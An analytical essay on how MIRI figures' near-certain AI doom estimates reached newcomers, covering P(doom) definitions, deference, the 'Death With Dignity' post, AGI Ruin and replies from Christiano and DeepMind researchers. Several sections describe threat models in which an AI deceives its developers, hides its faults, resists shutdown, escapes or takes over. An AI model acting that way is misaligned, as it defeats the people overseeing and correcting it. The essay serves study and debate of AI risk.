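# How the near-certain doom estimates of AI risk's founders spread to newcomers

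## MIRI, its founders and what they expected before 2022

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of the worry about it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A capable enough AGI with aims nobody intended could take control of the future away from people, or kill them. People who have studied this possibility for years put its chance at anywhere from a few per cent to near certainty. Some of the highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, particularly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares, who became its executive director in 2015. Soares is a founder only in a loose sense, but he is included here because he did as much as anyone to set out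 the institute's view that disaster is nearly certain. Both men began stating that view bluntly in public in 2022.

MIRI first set out to build AGI itself, according to Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which also credits Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with doing most to develop and popularise the concern about AI. In an essay he last revised in 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it was virtually certain to be deliberately misused and wanted a superintelligence to arrive before it. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to pass the human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. He later concluded that these plans had ignored how hard and how important alignment was. MIRI then spent years on mathematical research into alignment, but eventually gave up most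 of it for public advocacy.

MIRI's ideas reached most readers through internet forums. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss human reasoning and AI. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Anyone can read either site, and students comment under the same posts as grant-makers and senior researchers. A newcomer, meaning someone in roughly the first three years of studying or working on AI risk, can therefore come across a dispute between experts without knowing who they are or how many people share each view. Garfinkel worried about newcomers in particular because he thought they were especially likely to defer to well-known figures.

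### What a P(doom) figure measures

People on these forums often summarize their view of the danger as a "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Two people's figures may refer to different outcomes. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* complained that the term conflates AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by a takeover, and the loss of all value in the future, and expected the probabilities of these to differ a good deal. For example, an AI that seized power but kept people alive would count as doom under some definitions but not others.

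Estimates of catastrophe also depend on their time limit and on whether they assume AGI arrives. A figure for catastrophe by 2100 leaves out everything later, so it can't be higher than the same person's figure with no limit. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and an 80% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, can truthfully answer either 40% overall or 80% if AGI arrives. The LessWrong post argues for keeping these figures apart, because how hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently humanity will handle it are separate matters.

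A person's estimate can also combine their own reasoning with what they have heard from others. An independent impression, or inside view, is what someone believes from the arguments alone, while an all-things-considered view also takes other people's opinions into account. Suppose a student reads the main arguments and arrives at 10%. She then learns that two researchers she admires say 80%, assumes they noticed things she missed, and settles on 40%. Her independent impression is still 10%, but her all-things-considered view is 40%, and the difference is due to deference.

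That isn't foolish, but if she tells a friend "40%" and he takes it for another independent judgement, he counts the two researchers again. A chain of such steps is a deference cascade, which can make one opinion look like twenty. To guard against this, one contributor to the EA Forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a post about when advanced AI might arrive, usually states probabilities close to a "non-deference view", but admits that this is hard to separate from a view that defers to others, since the contributor's own views grew out of talking to other people.

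### From even odds to "incredibly grim"

The earliest figure for Yudkowsky's own P(doom) comes from his recollection, reported by Garfinkel, that it was "around the 50% range" in the early 2010s. People's memories of their old probabilities are not very reliable, and Garfinkel thought even 50% was higher than the arguments of that period justified. But if the recollection is roughly right, Yudkowsky had developed the classic arguments and found them convincing without yet thinking they made doom nearly certain, so something further led to his later pessimism.

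By September 2021 Yudkowsky no longer talked as if humanity had even odds of survival. MIRI's *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) is the transcript of a chat with invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. One guest asked how he would reassign the researchers present if he could dictate their work. Yudkowsky first answered that he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only hope for a "miracle", meaning a development that violated his model of the world, and put humanity in a better position to use one if it came. He called this trying to die "with more dignity".

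Yudkowsky's reasons were mainly technical. He expected whoever builds AGI first to have competitors between three months and two years behind. Some would be careless or would steal the code, so the first builder would have to use its AI to stop the rest. An AI strong enough for that, such as one that designs working nanotechnology, would produce plans that no human could check. Developers could train it only in settings where a mistake is survivable, and he expected good behaviour learned there to break down at higher levels of ability, where a system that had gone wrong would also hide it. A fatal error would leave nobody alive to correct the system. He thought two years was not nearly long enough to solve this.

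The guests questioned it. One thought it highly unlikely that a system which had seemed to follow human wishes would suddenly stop at some level of power, and expected warning signs that attentive people would notice. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who let MIRI use his name, agreed with most of Yudkowsky's specific points but was much more optimistic. He proposed never deploying an AI system without a mathematical proof that its behaviour stays within safe limits, and expected theorem-proving software to find such proofs and computers to check them quickly. Yudkowsky replied that one can prove things about the arithmetic inside a neural network without learning anything about what the network is trying to do in the outside world.

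Yudkowsky was as gloomy about the field as about the problem. Asked about the growth of the safety community, he said that nearly everyone was avoiding the hard part, and described most of the work as "fake or pointless or predictable". One exception was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's ideas were all wrong but at least foundational, and that with ten more like him "something might go right". In a preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky passed on a warning from the researcher Andrew Critch that gloom about cooperation between AI developers can be self-fulfilling. He did not put a percentage on doom anywhere in the conversation.

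### The number Soares wrote down

Soares did give one in the same month. Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had broken the danger into steps and multiplied their probabilities. In the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he estimated a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 and called the estimate highly unstable. He raised it to more than 10% about a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the EA Forum.

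Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought 5% much too low. He worked from a short version of the argument with three premises, each conditional on the ones before:

- By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands how power works in the world. Soares gave this 85%.
- It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do and still look attractive to deploy. He gave this 95%.
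- Systems of the dangerous sort, once deployed, disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. He gave this 95% as well.

Multiplying 0.85 by 0.95 and again by 0.95 gives about 0.77, or a 77% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Of the remaining 23 percentage points, 15 come from the chance that the technology doesn't arrive by then and only about 8 from things going well after it does. Soares himself remarked that most of the hope lay in having more time than he expected. If the technology does arrive by 2070, the chance of catastrophe is about 90%, so someone repeating "Soares's P(doom)" could pick either figure. Both figures are for disempowerment, which need not mean that everyone dies.

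He thought 77% was probably a bit low, because some routes to catastrophe, such as someone deploying a system by accident, fall outside the three premises. He also suspected himself of the "multi-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many steps and gives each a cautious probability, so that the product comes out too small. But he told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

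The gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% is easier to see in odds. Carlsmith's estimate is odds of 1 to 19 and Soares's is a little over 3 to 1, so the odds have to double about six times to get from the first to the second. Going from 77% to 99% takes nearly five more doublings. A reader who rounds Soares's estimate up to "basically certain" therefore adds almost as much as the gap between him and Carlsmith.

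On its index page for the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, MIRI recommends the review as a good summary of its leadership's "qualitative views" on timelines and the probability of catastrophe. That makes the review the best record in writing of what MIRI's leaders believed in 2021, although the numbers are Soares's quick estimates and not an official position. MIRI also printed part of the review at the start of Yudkowsky's September chat. The figure in that extract, 85%, is the chance of AGI by 2070, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a chance of doom.

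### The conversations of late 2021

The chat and the review came out shortly before a much longer series, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited from chatroom logs and left close to raw. The EA Forum's copy, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists the people who argued with Yudkowsky and Soares: Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Christiano, by then at the Alignment Research Center. MIRI posted most of the logs on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and its own blog at the same time, so a newcomer to any of these sites could come across them.

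The debate with Ngo was mainly about "pivotal acts", actions that stop any later AGI from destroying the world. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky held that an AI capable of such an act has to search through possible futures for ones that score well, and that this kind of search is very dangerous by default. Soares offered an analogy with a laser that must hit a small, distant target. A good plan includes ways of refocusing through fog and steering around mirrors. In his analogy, humans who try to switch an AI off or change its aims are obstacles like the fog and mirrors, and a plan built to overcome every obstacle will tend to overcome them too. Ngo doubted that this picture predicted much about real systems. He expected narrower AI to outdo people in many kinds of scientific research, and was hopeful about training systems on bounded tasks with human feedback.

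Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how quickly AI would advance. He expected its influence to grow gradually and predictably as developers scaled up existing systems, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive advance to surprise people and quickly lead to abilities that could save or destroy the world. The difference matters because a gradual rise would give developers many chances to see a method fail and repair it.

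Shah objected more directly to the confidence. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations: AMA / Discussion* (2022), the thread that closed the series, participants discussed Yudkowsky's point that people talk themselves into hope by combining attractive features that no real system could have together. One of them compared this to claiming to picture a number that is both odd and even. Shah accepted the abstract point but said it showed only that the chance of doom is at least as high as the rosiest combination suggests, which is roughly zero. His own estimate was already well above zero, and he saw nothing in the argument to justify "doom is near-inevitable". Another participant answered that leaving even one detail unspecified could let a person believe in a 5% chance of doom when the truth was 100%. I find Shah's reply stronger. He said that loose thinking produces error in a known direction only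 if the thinker is already biased towards optimism, and whether he had that bias was the point in dispute.

AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) includes the whole series, although several of the speakers argued throughout it against near-certainty of doom.

### Words from Yudkowsky, numbers from other people

In these texts Yudkowsky used vivid language but gave no percentage, so readers supplied one. In June 2022, Garfinkel described Yudkowsky's view as a "virtually 100%" chance that AI kills everyone. A commenter under Garfinkel's post put it at "something like 99.99%" and calculated that this made work on preventing human extinction from pandemics 10,000 times less valuable, since it matters only in the one world in 10,000 that survives AI. At 99% the factor would be 100, so the size of the reduction depends on the extra nines, which the commenter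 added.

Yudkowsky had long disliked this sort of number. Another commenter on the P(doom) post quotes his 2008 advice against giving probabilities that don't come from a numerical procedure: "Numbers should come from numbers." In the thread reproduced in the post, he objects that people with the same P(doom) may have wildly different models of the world, that a useful figure would depend on what people do about AI, and that people use the number socially as a kind of astrological sign. He also points out that his bluntest essay, from April 2022, never gave an absolute figure. Readers could reasonably take "everybody still dies" to mean near-certainty. But MIRI calls his word "miracle" hyperbolic, so readers can't tell from it whether he means 95% or 99.99%.

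A newcomer in 2022 who put the chance of doom at 90% could have reached that estimate in three ways. She may have followed the argument about careless competitors and uncheckable plans and found it sound. She may have trusted Yudkowsky or Soares, or a friend who trusted them. Or she may have feared AI before she ever opened LessWrong and gone there for that reason, while her calmer classmates took up something else. In that last case nobody changed her mind, and the group she joined looks pessimistic because of a selection effect. Her estimate alone doesn't show whether it came from the arguments, from trust or from selection.

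## The April 2022 declaration that humanity would probably lose

Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new “Death With Dignity” strategy* on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He opened by calling it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment, or even "go out with much of a fight". He suggested that, since survival was unattainable, people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky also described how he expected events to go. Work by Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, might one day let someone at DeepMind warn that a system in training could be planning to deceive its makers. Managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know, because people can detect such a plan without knowing how to build a system that lacks one. The evidence would be uncertain and competitors close behind, so the managers would carry on. If DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped,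 he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later. Still, he thought humanity would die with more dignity if it had at least heard the warning than if nobody had looked for such a plan.

### How much of it was a joke

Most of the essay is imagined questions and Yudkowsky's answers. The last questioner points out the date and asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" he answers, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if things get that desperate. When the questioner asks which of the two to believe, he says to decide by working out what is true.

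Many readers couldn't tell what he meant. A MIRI colleague tried to clarify this in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. According to the colleague, only the title and that last answer were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, with no more hyperbole than usual, although phrases like "0%" were not strictly literal.

His earlier remarks support this. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects examples from November 2021 to March 2022 of him ranking imagined disasters by how competently people behave in them. For example, a developer who sees bad behaviour in testing and proceeds anyway dies with less dignity than one who backs off. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a critical reply to the essay, recalled hearing Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days of the year. Even so, the speaker in Secular Solstice's *Pascal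 Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a midwinter gathering, quotes the essay's definition of dignity and admits to not knowing how seriously to take it.

The words "MIRI announces" in the joke title made one man's view look like an institute's finding. The colleague explained that MIRI had adopted no such strategy and did not expect its researchers to share the outlook. The colleague said only that a plurality of the decision-making weight in MIRI's research leadership lay with people who thought humanity's chances were very low, so the pessimists may not have held a majority. Five MIRI researchers had answered a survey the year before, putting the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The colleague quoted these figures without the wording of the question and warned that five people might not be typical, but three of them were far from certain. Elsewhere in the discussion, a co-worker of Yudkowsky's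 noted that most people working full-time on alignment had a far lower P(doom) than he did. A newcomer would have had to find these corrections among more than 500 comments. MIRI did turn to public advocacy later, as MIRI (2024) reported in its April newsletter.

### Dignity as a unit of measurement

Yudkowsky gave "dignity" a technical definition. He measured it in humanity's log odds of survival, so a project earns dignity points according to how much it improves those odds. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds in bits are log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Doubling the odds always adds one bit, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point:

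| Chance of survival before | Odds before | Chance after adding one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% therefore earns as much dignity as raising it from 50% to about 67%, although the second improvement adds more than 1,600 times as much probability. Yudkowsky joked that a project which doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" is worth one bit. The zeros must be rounded figures, since doubling a true zero leaves it at zero.

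The measure helps someone compare projects even when they expect defeat. Suppose a researcher puts humanity's chance of survival at 0.01% and can choose between a project that would raise it to 0.02% and one that would raise it to 0.011%. Rounded to the nearest per cent, the chance is zero either way, so both projects look pointless. In bits, the first is worth 1 and the second about 0.14. Ordinary probabilities would rank the projects in the same order, so the advantage is mainly psychological. Measured in bits, the gains look large enough to care about.

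Bits also add up, so thirteen projects worth one bit each would raise the chance of survival from 0.01% to about 45% if their effects really combined. Yudkowsky granted that enough dignity would mean not dying at all, but told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, followed by more bad news and then extinction.

One commenter found a flaw in log odds as a goal. If one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and a gamble leaves it with either 0.1% or 1%, each equally likely, the gamble is better because its overall chance is 0.55%. But the average of its log odds corresponds to only about 0.32%, so someone maximizing average log odds would turn it down. A reply in the thread compared the situation to betting. A gambler who expects many more bets would be unwise to take one with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance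 of ruin. Similarly, people with further chances to improve humanity's position can pursue small gains that build on each other, while still judging the long run by absolute probability.

Yudkowsky used the absolute probability of survival to decide how hard to work. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked about as likely as not, because effort matters more at those odds. By 2022 he was taking some time off. Dignity points were therefore a way to choose between projects and stay motivated, and he didn't treat every point as worth the same sacrifice.

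### Why hopelessness did not justify desperate plans

Much of the essay argues against the idea that people who expect to lose can't make matters worse by trying a wild plan. Yudkowsky imagined a person with a clever scheme who reasons that if it can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so she may as well assume that it will. He thought people rarely stop at one such assumption. If she makes three, each with an independent 10% chance of being true, there is only a one in a thousand chance that the world is the one she is planning for. Otherwise, her preparations may be useless or harmful. If humanity did survive, he expected it to be because some people had kept a realistic picture of their situation and could use the sort of "miracle" he had hoped for in 2021.

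He also thought that plans in an untested field go wrong far more often than their inventors expect. A plan that looks 40% likely to succeed has, in his words, "a 0% chance of working in real life". Even one that seemed certain to him might work about half the time.

Yudkowsky's example of an unethical scheme was robbing a bank to help the poor. People who count only the money received forget the chance of getting caught, the damage to trust, and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same. He thought people who don't notice such consequences unprompted should stop calculating and follow their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He rejected comforting lies for similar reasons. Exaggerating the hope might attract money and keep people calm, but nobody would then have reason to believe the liars if they asked for help with a real opportunity.

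He allowed that there might be room to debate breaking a moral rule if doing so would really save the world. But "my ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. When the situation is nearly hopeless, that excuse no longer applies, because the scheme will almost certainly fail and leave only the harm.

This is a good argument against most desperate schemes, but it depends on a separate forecast that extreme plans don't work in practice. A reader could accept Yudkowsky's P(doom) and reject that forecast, which would be worse than accepting neither. Yudkowsky knew of this risk. One of his imagined questioners says that some of his self-described fans don't seem safe to be around, and he answers that he failed to teach them what he knew. He decided to speak plainly anyway, because avoiding panic hadn't helped and there were no plans left for panic to disrupt.

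### Other ways to keep going

Several of the best-known replies disputed only how people should respond to the estimate. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, assumed for the sake of argument that a solution in time was very improbable. He compared chasing dignity to standing outside a locked vault in which your mother is starving and looking for plans that would be dignified if the door happened to have a fault. You could instead look for plans that get her out. He thought this second search could take full account of the poor odds and was more likely to find something useful.

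Turner's deeper objection was that the goal of trying is too easy to satisfy. He quoted an older essay by Yudkowsky, in which a person who only wants to try to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and be content. Someone who aims to "maximize the probability" can likewise decide that the first plan she thinks of does this. Turner also wanted to give newcomers more guidance. He would tell them that the situation was bleak and that each of them was unlikely to save the world, then advise those still interested to learn deep learning and practise careful reasoning, so that there would be enough trained people if a breakthrough came.

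*MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a short summary posted on LessWrong, offers an answer to Turner. A person who thinks she can't achieve her goal tends to give up. Ideally she would change her psychology, but that is very hard. She could instead persuade herself that success is likely, or adopt a goal within reach, such as improving the odds. Both carry risks, but a false belief spreads into her other beliefs and spoils her predictions about AI, so changing the goal probably does less damage. That comparison seems right, but it doesn't help someone like Turner, who could keep both the original goal and the grim forecast.

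Ladish accepted that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise its log odds of survival, but he objected to the name "dying with dignity". It reminded him of terminally ill patients who accept death, and he found it depressing. He preferred a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a player who is losing badly "plays to her outs" by working out which cards could still save her and playing as if they will come. He thought the strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed.

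Critics replied that a Magic player can often work out which cards would save her, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. Someone who treats the few ways she can think of as the only ones may ruin others she hasn't noticed. For instance, she might decide that buying time is the only hope and back a reckless way to do it. Ladish had partly anticipated this objection. In his version, people might spend most of their time looking for outs, and he rejected crazy or violent plans for the same reasons Yudkowsky did. He told the critics that he knew of no outs himself, but worried that talk of dying would stop people from looking for any.

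*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* argues that people can find reason to act without a new goal by using expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. It credits the idea to Ryan Greenblatt. Raising humanity's chances from 0.01% to 0.02% adds one chance in 10,000 of saving about eight billion people, equivalent to saving 800,000 lives before counting future generations. That is reason enough to act, but it may not motivate a discouraged person, which was the problem Yudkowsky had set out to solve.

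Connor Leahy, who co-founded the open-source AI group EleutherAI and ran the alignment company Conjecture, was more favourable. In an interview he compared dignity points to "reward shaping", an AI training method that gives a system partial credit for steps towards a distant goal. Leahy expected to die, but found it healthier to value coming close than to treat every failure as worthless. He also valued the essay as a safeguard, because he thought anyone who concluded that blowing up the chip maker TSMC was a good idea had shown they couldn't reason safely about consequences and should aim for dignity instead. Partial credit has the weakness Turner described, since a person can earn it without getting nearer to the goal. A commenter in another discussion insisted that people earn Yudkowsky's points only by improving the odds, however hard they try.

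### What the upvotes endorsed

One commenter wrote that seeing the essay "so strongly upvoted" made them feel they were going crazy. They hadn't enjoyed it and didn't see how it would help anyone reduce the risk. Others reported distress or new resolve. A reader who had upvoted it liked people talking candidly about their views and thought the framing would help some of those working on the problem. Another wasn't sure "candid" was the right word, because they had taken so long to work out whether Yudkowsky meant it. Readers could therefore upvote the essay because they appreciated its frankness or approved of its warning about ethics, without agreeing that humanity was doomed. A newcomer could easily mistake the score for a poll on the probability of doom.

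Yudkowsky argued at some length that people should improve the log odds of survival, avoid deceiving themselves or others, and not do anything monstrous out of despair. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% could accept nearly all of this advice. The post's bleak mood reached readers without needing an argument. He offered very little support for his estimate that doom was nearly certain. His sketch about DeepMind describes a failure without showing that it is likely, and he spends only a sentence on his 2021 claim that friendliness learned in training won't last as an AI becomes more capable. When a commenter complained that he kept sharing an extreme probability without explaining it, the MIRI colleague pointed to the long chat logs from 2021. Yudkowsky published a fuller technical case in June 2022.

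Yudkowsky didn't ask readers to take the estimate on trust either. Near the end, a questioner asks whether to give his worldview some small probability. He answers that he would "frankly rather" they didn't if they would do so only out of a sense of obligation.

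## The list of lethal difficulties and the replies from other researchers

Yudkowsky made his fuller case in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which has 43 numbered points. He had tried several times to write an orderly version and settled for what he called a poorly organized list of "individual rants". Points 1 to 9 cover why powerful AI is deadly and why people can't simply decide not to build it. Points 10 to 36 cover why the known methods of alignment would fail. The last seven are about the people working on the problem, who he thought were not on course to solve it.

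The list is hard for beginners. Yudkowsky assumed that readers already accepted two ideas. One is orthogonality, which holds that a highly intelligent AI could pursue almost any goal. The other is instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. He wrote that anyone who didn't know these terms needed a different introduction. MIRI later published a lightly edited version that explains both at the start. Other people wrote easier texts, such as *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, which rearranges the points by theme, and *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which gives ten simpler reasons for the same conclusion.

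Yudkowsky set a low bar for success. He would gladly accept an AI that could carry out some world-changing feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but he claimed that humanity would not work out what was in the textbook in time.

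### The points that carry the conclusion

Yudkowsky traced most of the danger to point 3, which concerns the "first critical try". Scientists usually get as many attempts at a hard problem as they need, but he argued, as he had in 2021, that nobody would survive a fatal error to correct it. His examples of a dangerous enough system include one that can design nanotechnology and pay an unsuspecting person to mix the ingredients, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. In his view, people can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they have to get the first dangerous one right.

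They would also have to do it quickly, because Yudkowsky expected five other developers to catch up with the leader within two years. A weak, safe AI would not stop them, so the leader would need one strong enough for a pivotal act, the kind of action he had debated with Ngo. His usual example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He didn't recommend this, but thought it showed roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

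Yudkowsky also gave several reasons for his earlier claim that good behaviour learned in safe training would not last as a system became more capable. One was that a weak system with the wrong aims may cooperate because it has no better option, while a stronger one may be able to escape.

In point 13 he added a rough calculation. Some alignment problems appear only once a system reaches a certain level of ability, and one of these is deceiving its programmers. If deception appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, then around half of them will first appear in systems that may already be hiding their faults.

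Yudkowsky's main evidence that good behaviour can fail to last came from human evolution. Natural selection shaped people solely to pass on their genes, yet people don't pursue that goal and have invented contraception. By his account, they broke from it late, in a burst of new technology that came after the start of farming, itself some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. He expected something similar from gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly making small adjustments to reduce its errors.

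He thought there was a general reason for this. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal if the system behaves well in every training case. The system's abilities can therefore carry over to new situations while its good behaviour does not. Instrumental convergence also makes it hard to switch off a system that has gone wrong. Researchers call a system that accepts correction and shutdown "corrigible", and MIRI had tried and failed to find a mathematical description of one. Inspecting the network's thoughts might not help either, because developers who penalise every bad thought they detect are partly training the system to have bad thoughts they can't detect.

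Even if all this is true, enough able researchers might still solve the problem. Yudkowsky's estimate therefore also depends on his last seven points, in which he dismissed nearly all existing research as noise and said there was no plan.

### How separate difficulties become near-certainty

Yudkowsky did not multiply any probabilities in the list. Whether many difficulties add up to near-certain doom depends on whether people must overcome all of them and on whether success with one makes success with the others more likely. As an example with invented numbers, if humanity had to overcome ten independent difficulties and had a 70% chance with each, its chance of overcoming them all would be about 3%. If researchers instead had five independent approaches to alignment, each with a 20% chance of working, and needed only one to work, their chance of success would be about 67%.

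| What survival requires | How the chances are related | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming all ten difficulties | Independent | 3% |
| Overcoming all ten difficulties | Partly linked | 30% |
| Overcoming all ten difficulties | All succeed or fail together | 70% |
| One of five approaches working | Independent | 67% |
| One of five approaches working | All succeed or fail together | 20% |

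In the partly linked case, alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, with a 95% chance of overcoming each difficulty, or hard, with only a 45% chance. The average is still 70% for each difficulty, but the chance of overcoming all ten is about ten times what it would be if the difficulties were independent. One shared cause might be the speed of AI progress, since slow progress would give researchers more time for every problem on the list.

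A reader of the list can commit Soares's multi-stage fallacy in reverse and make survival look too unlikely. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) objected to counting only the ways to fail: "Alignment hopes, like alignment concerns, can be disjunctive." He meant that one success among several may be enough.

Yudkowsky could answer that all five approaches face the same obstacle, because each has to work on the first critical try. If he is 95% sure that this obstacle defeats every approach, and the approaches are otherwise independent, the chance of survival falls from 67% to about 3%. But to reach 99.99% doom, he would have to put the chance that he is wrong about the obstacle at no more than about 1 in 6,700. The number of difficulties therefore matters less than how confident he can be about the few that would defeat every approach.

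### Where Christiano agreed and where he didn't

Christiano's reply came out on 19 June 2022 and opened with 19 points of agreement. He thought AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that people might not agree about the danger until they already faced it. He expected a ban on powerful AI to be very hard to negotiate. He also agreed that many alignment projects made no progress on the main difficulties. He later explained that he had included the agreements partly so that nobody would think he was arguing that everything was fine.

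He followed them with 27 disagreements, which he described as "mostly stated without argument". He accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn from experiments before it. Researchers already had small models of alignment failures to study. He worried that a company can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to do the work. He thought this made the institutional problem much worse but didn't make the scientific problem so much harder.

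Christiano also expected more warning of the danger. He thought that before any AI could build nanotechnology, other AIs would have done slightly less impressive things. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and he thought this would weed out any system that hid its abilities. Developers would also keep training systems as they improved, so good behaviour would never have to survive one large jump in ability. Half of the problems might appear only after deception, but he pointed out that people who fail to solve deception die anyway, while those who solve it can go on to study the rest. The later problems therefore change the odds less than Yudkowsky's calculation suggests.

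Gradual progress would leave time for AI to help with alignment. Christiano expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. Yudkowsky thought people could not check any AI plan powerful enough to save them. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. That is a good reason to expect useful help from an honest AI, but a weaker reason to expect it from a dishonest one, which would look for errors that its checkers tend to miss.

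He thought that breeding animals was a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. If people had been bred to be friendly and to accept correction, he thought they would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour, though the breeding might stop working far beyond that range. Disaster is still possible under this comparison, but there is much less reason to think it nearly certain.

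Christiano's most damaging objection was that Yudkowsky often showed that one version of an idea would fail, then treated the whole line of research as hopeless. To justify that conclusion, Yudkowsky would have to show that no version later researchers might invent could work. Christiano noticed that Yudkowsky readily assumed a future AI would find some way to cause trouble, but gave future researchers much less credit for finding a way to prevent it. He also considered MIRI's failure to describe a corrigible agent weak evidence, since he thought MIRI would fail at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. He thought people mostly didn't know how hard alignment was because so little effort had gone into it.

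In the comments, Christiano put the risk of losing control through this kind of AI failure at "more like 20% than 99.99%", with extinction slightly less likely. He chose 99.99% as a contrast, and the number does not come from Yudkowsky's list. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 99.99% is 9,999 to 1, a difference of about 15 doublings. The gap between Carlsmith and Soares was about six doublings. One reader was relieved, having guessed from Christiano's reply that his figure would be anywhere from 30% to 90%. This reader had evidently learned little about his P(doom) from a careful list of agreements and disagreements.

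*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, traces the dispute to three sources: how fast AI will improve, whether alignment methods suited to today's kind of AI can work, and what kind of argument should persuade people. A newcomer could follow the first two in Christiano's and Yudkowsky's posts but would find few full arguments there, because both men mostly stated conclusions they had reached over many years.

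### Eight researchers at DeepMind go through the list

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions of the 43 points without signing them. They rated the points on a scale from agree to disagree, some of them working from one- or two-sentence summaries. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) names the points that drew the most agreement, the most disagreement and the most division. Counted by part of the list, they come out as follows:

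| Part of the list | Most agreement | Most divided | Most disagreement | Not singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the danger is hard to avoid (1–9) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether training carries over (10–15) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Giving a system the right goals (16–24) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Understanding and checking AI (25–33) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Other schemes (34–36) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The state of the field (37–43) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
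| Total | 9 | 16 | 4 | 14 |

The team largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that training a system on a goal doesn't reliably make it pursue that goal. They largely rejected the claim that someone must use AI for a pivotal act. They thought people did need to end the dangerous period, but not necessarily through one sudden move by a small group. They also rejected the claim that a surviving world must have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wanted. They were divided over whether countries could cooperate to avoid AGI and whether abilities carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does.

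Agreeing with a point often didn't mean agreeing that it added much to the risk. For example, all four people who commented on point 26 mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that detecting a deadly plan doesn't show anyone how to build a system without one. But one added that detecting such a plan would "massively" change the situation, because it would transform the debate among AI companies and governments. The organisers concluded that they should have asked for two ratings, one for whether each statement was true and one for how much it added to the risk.

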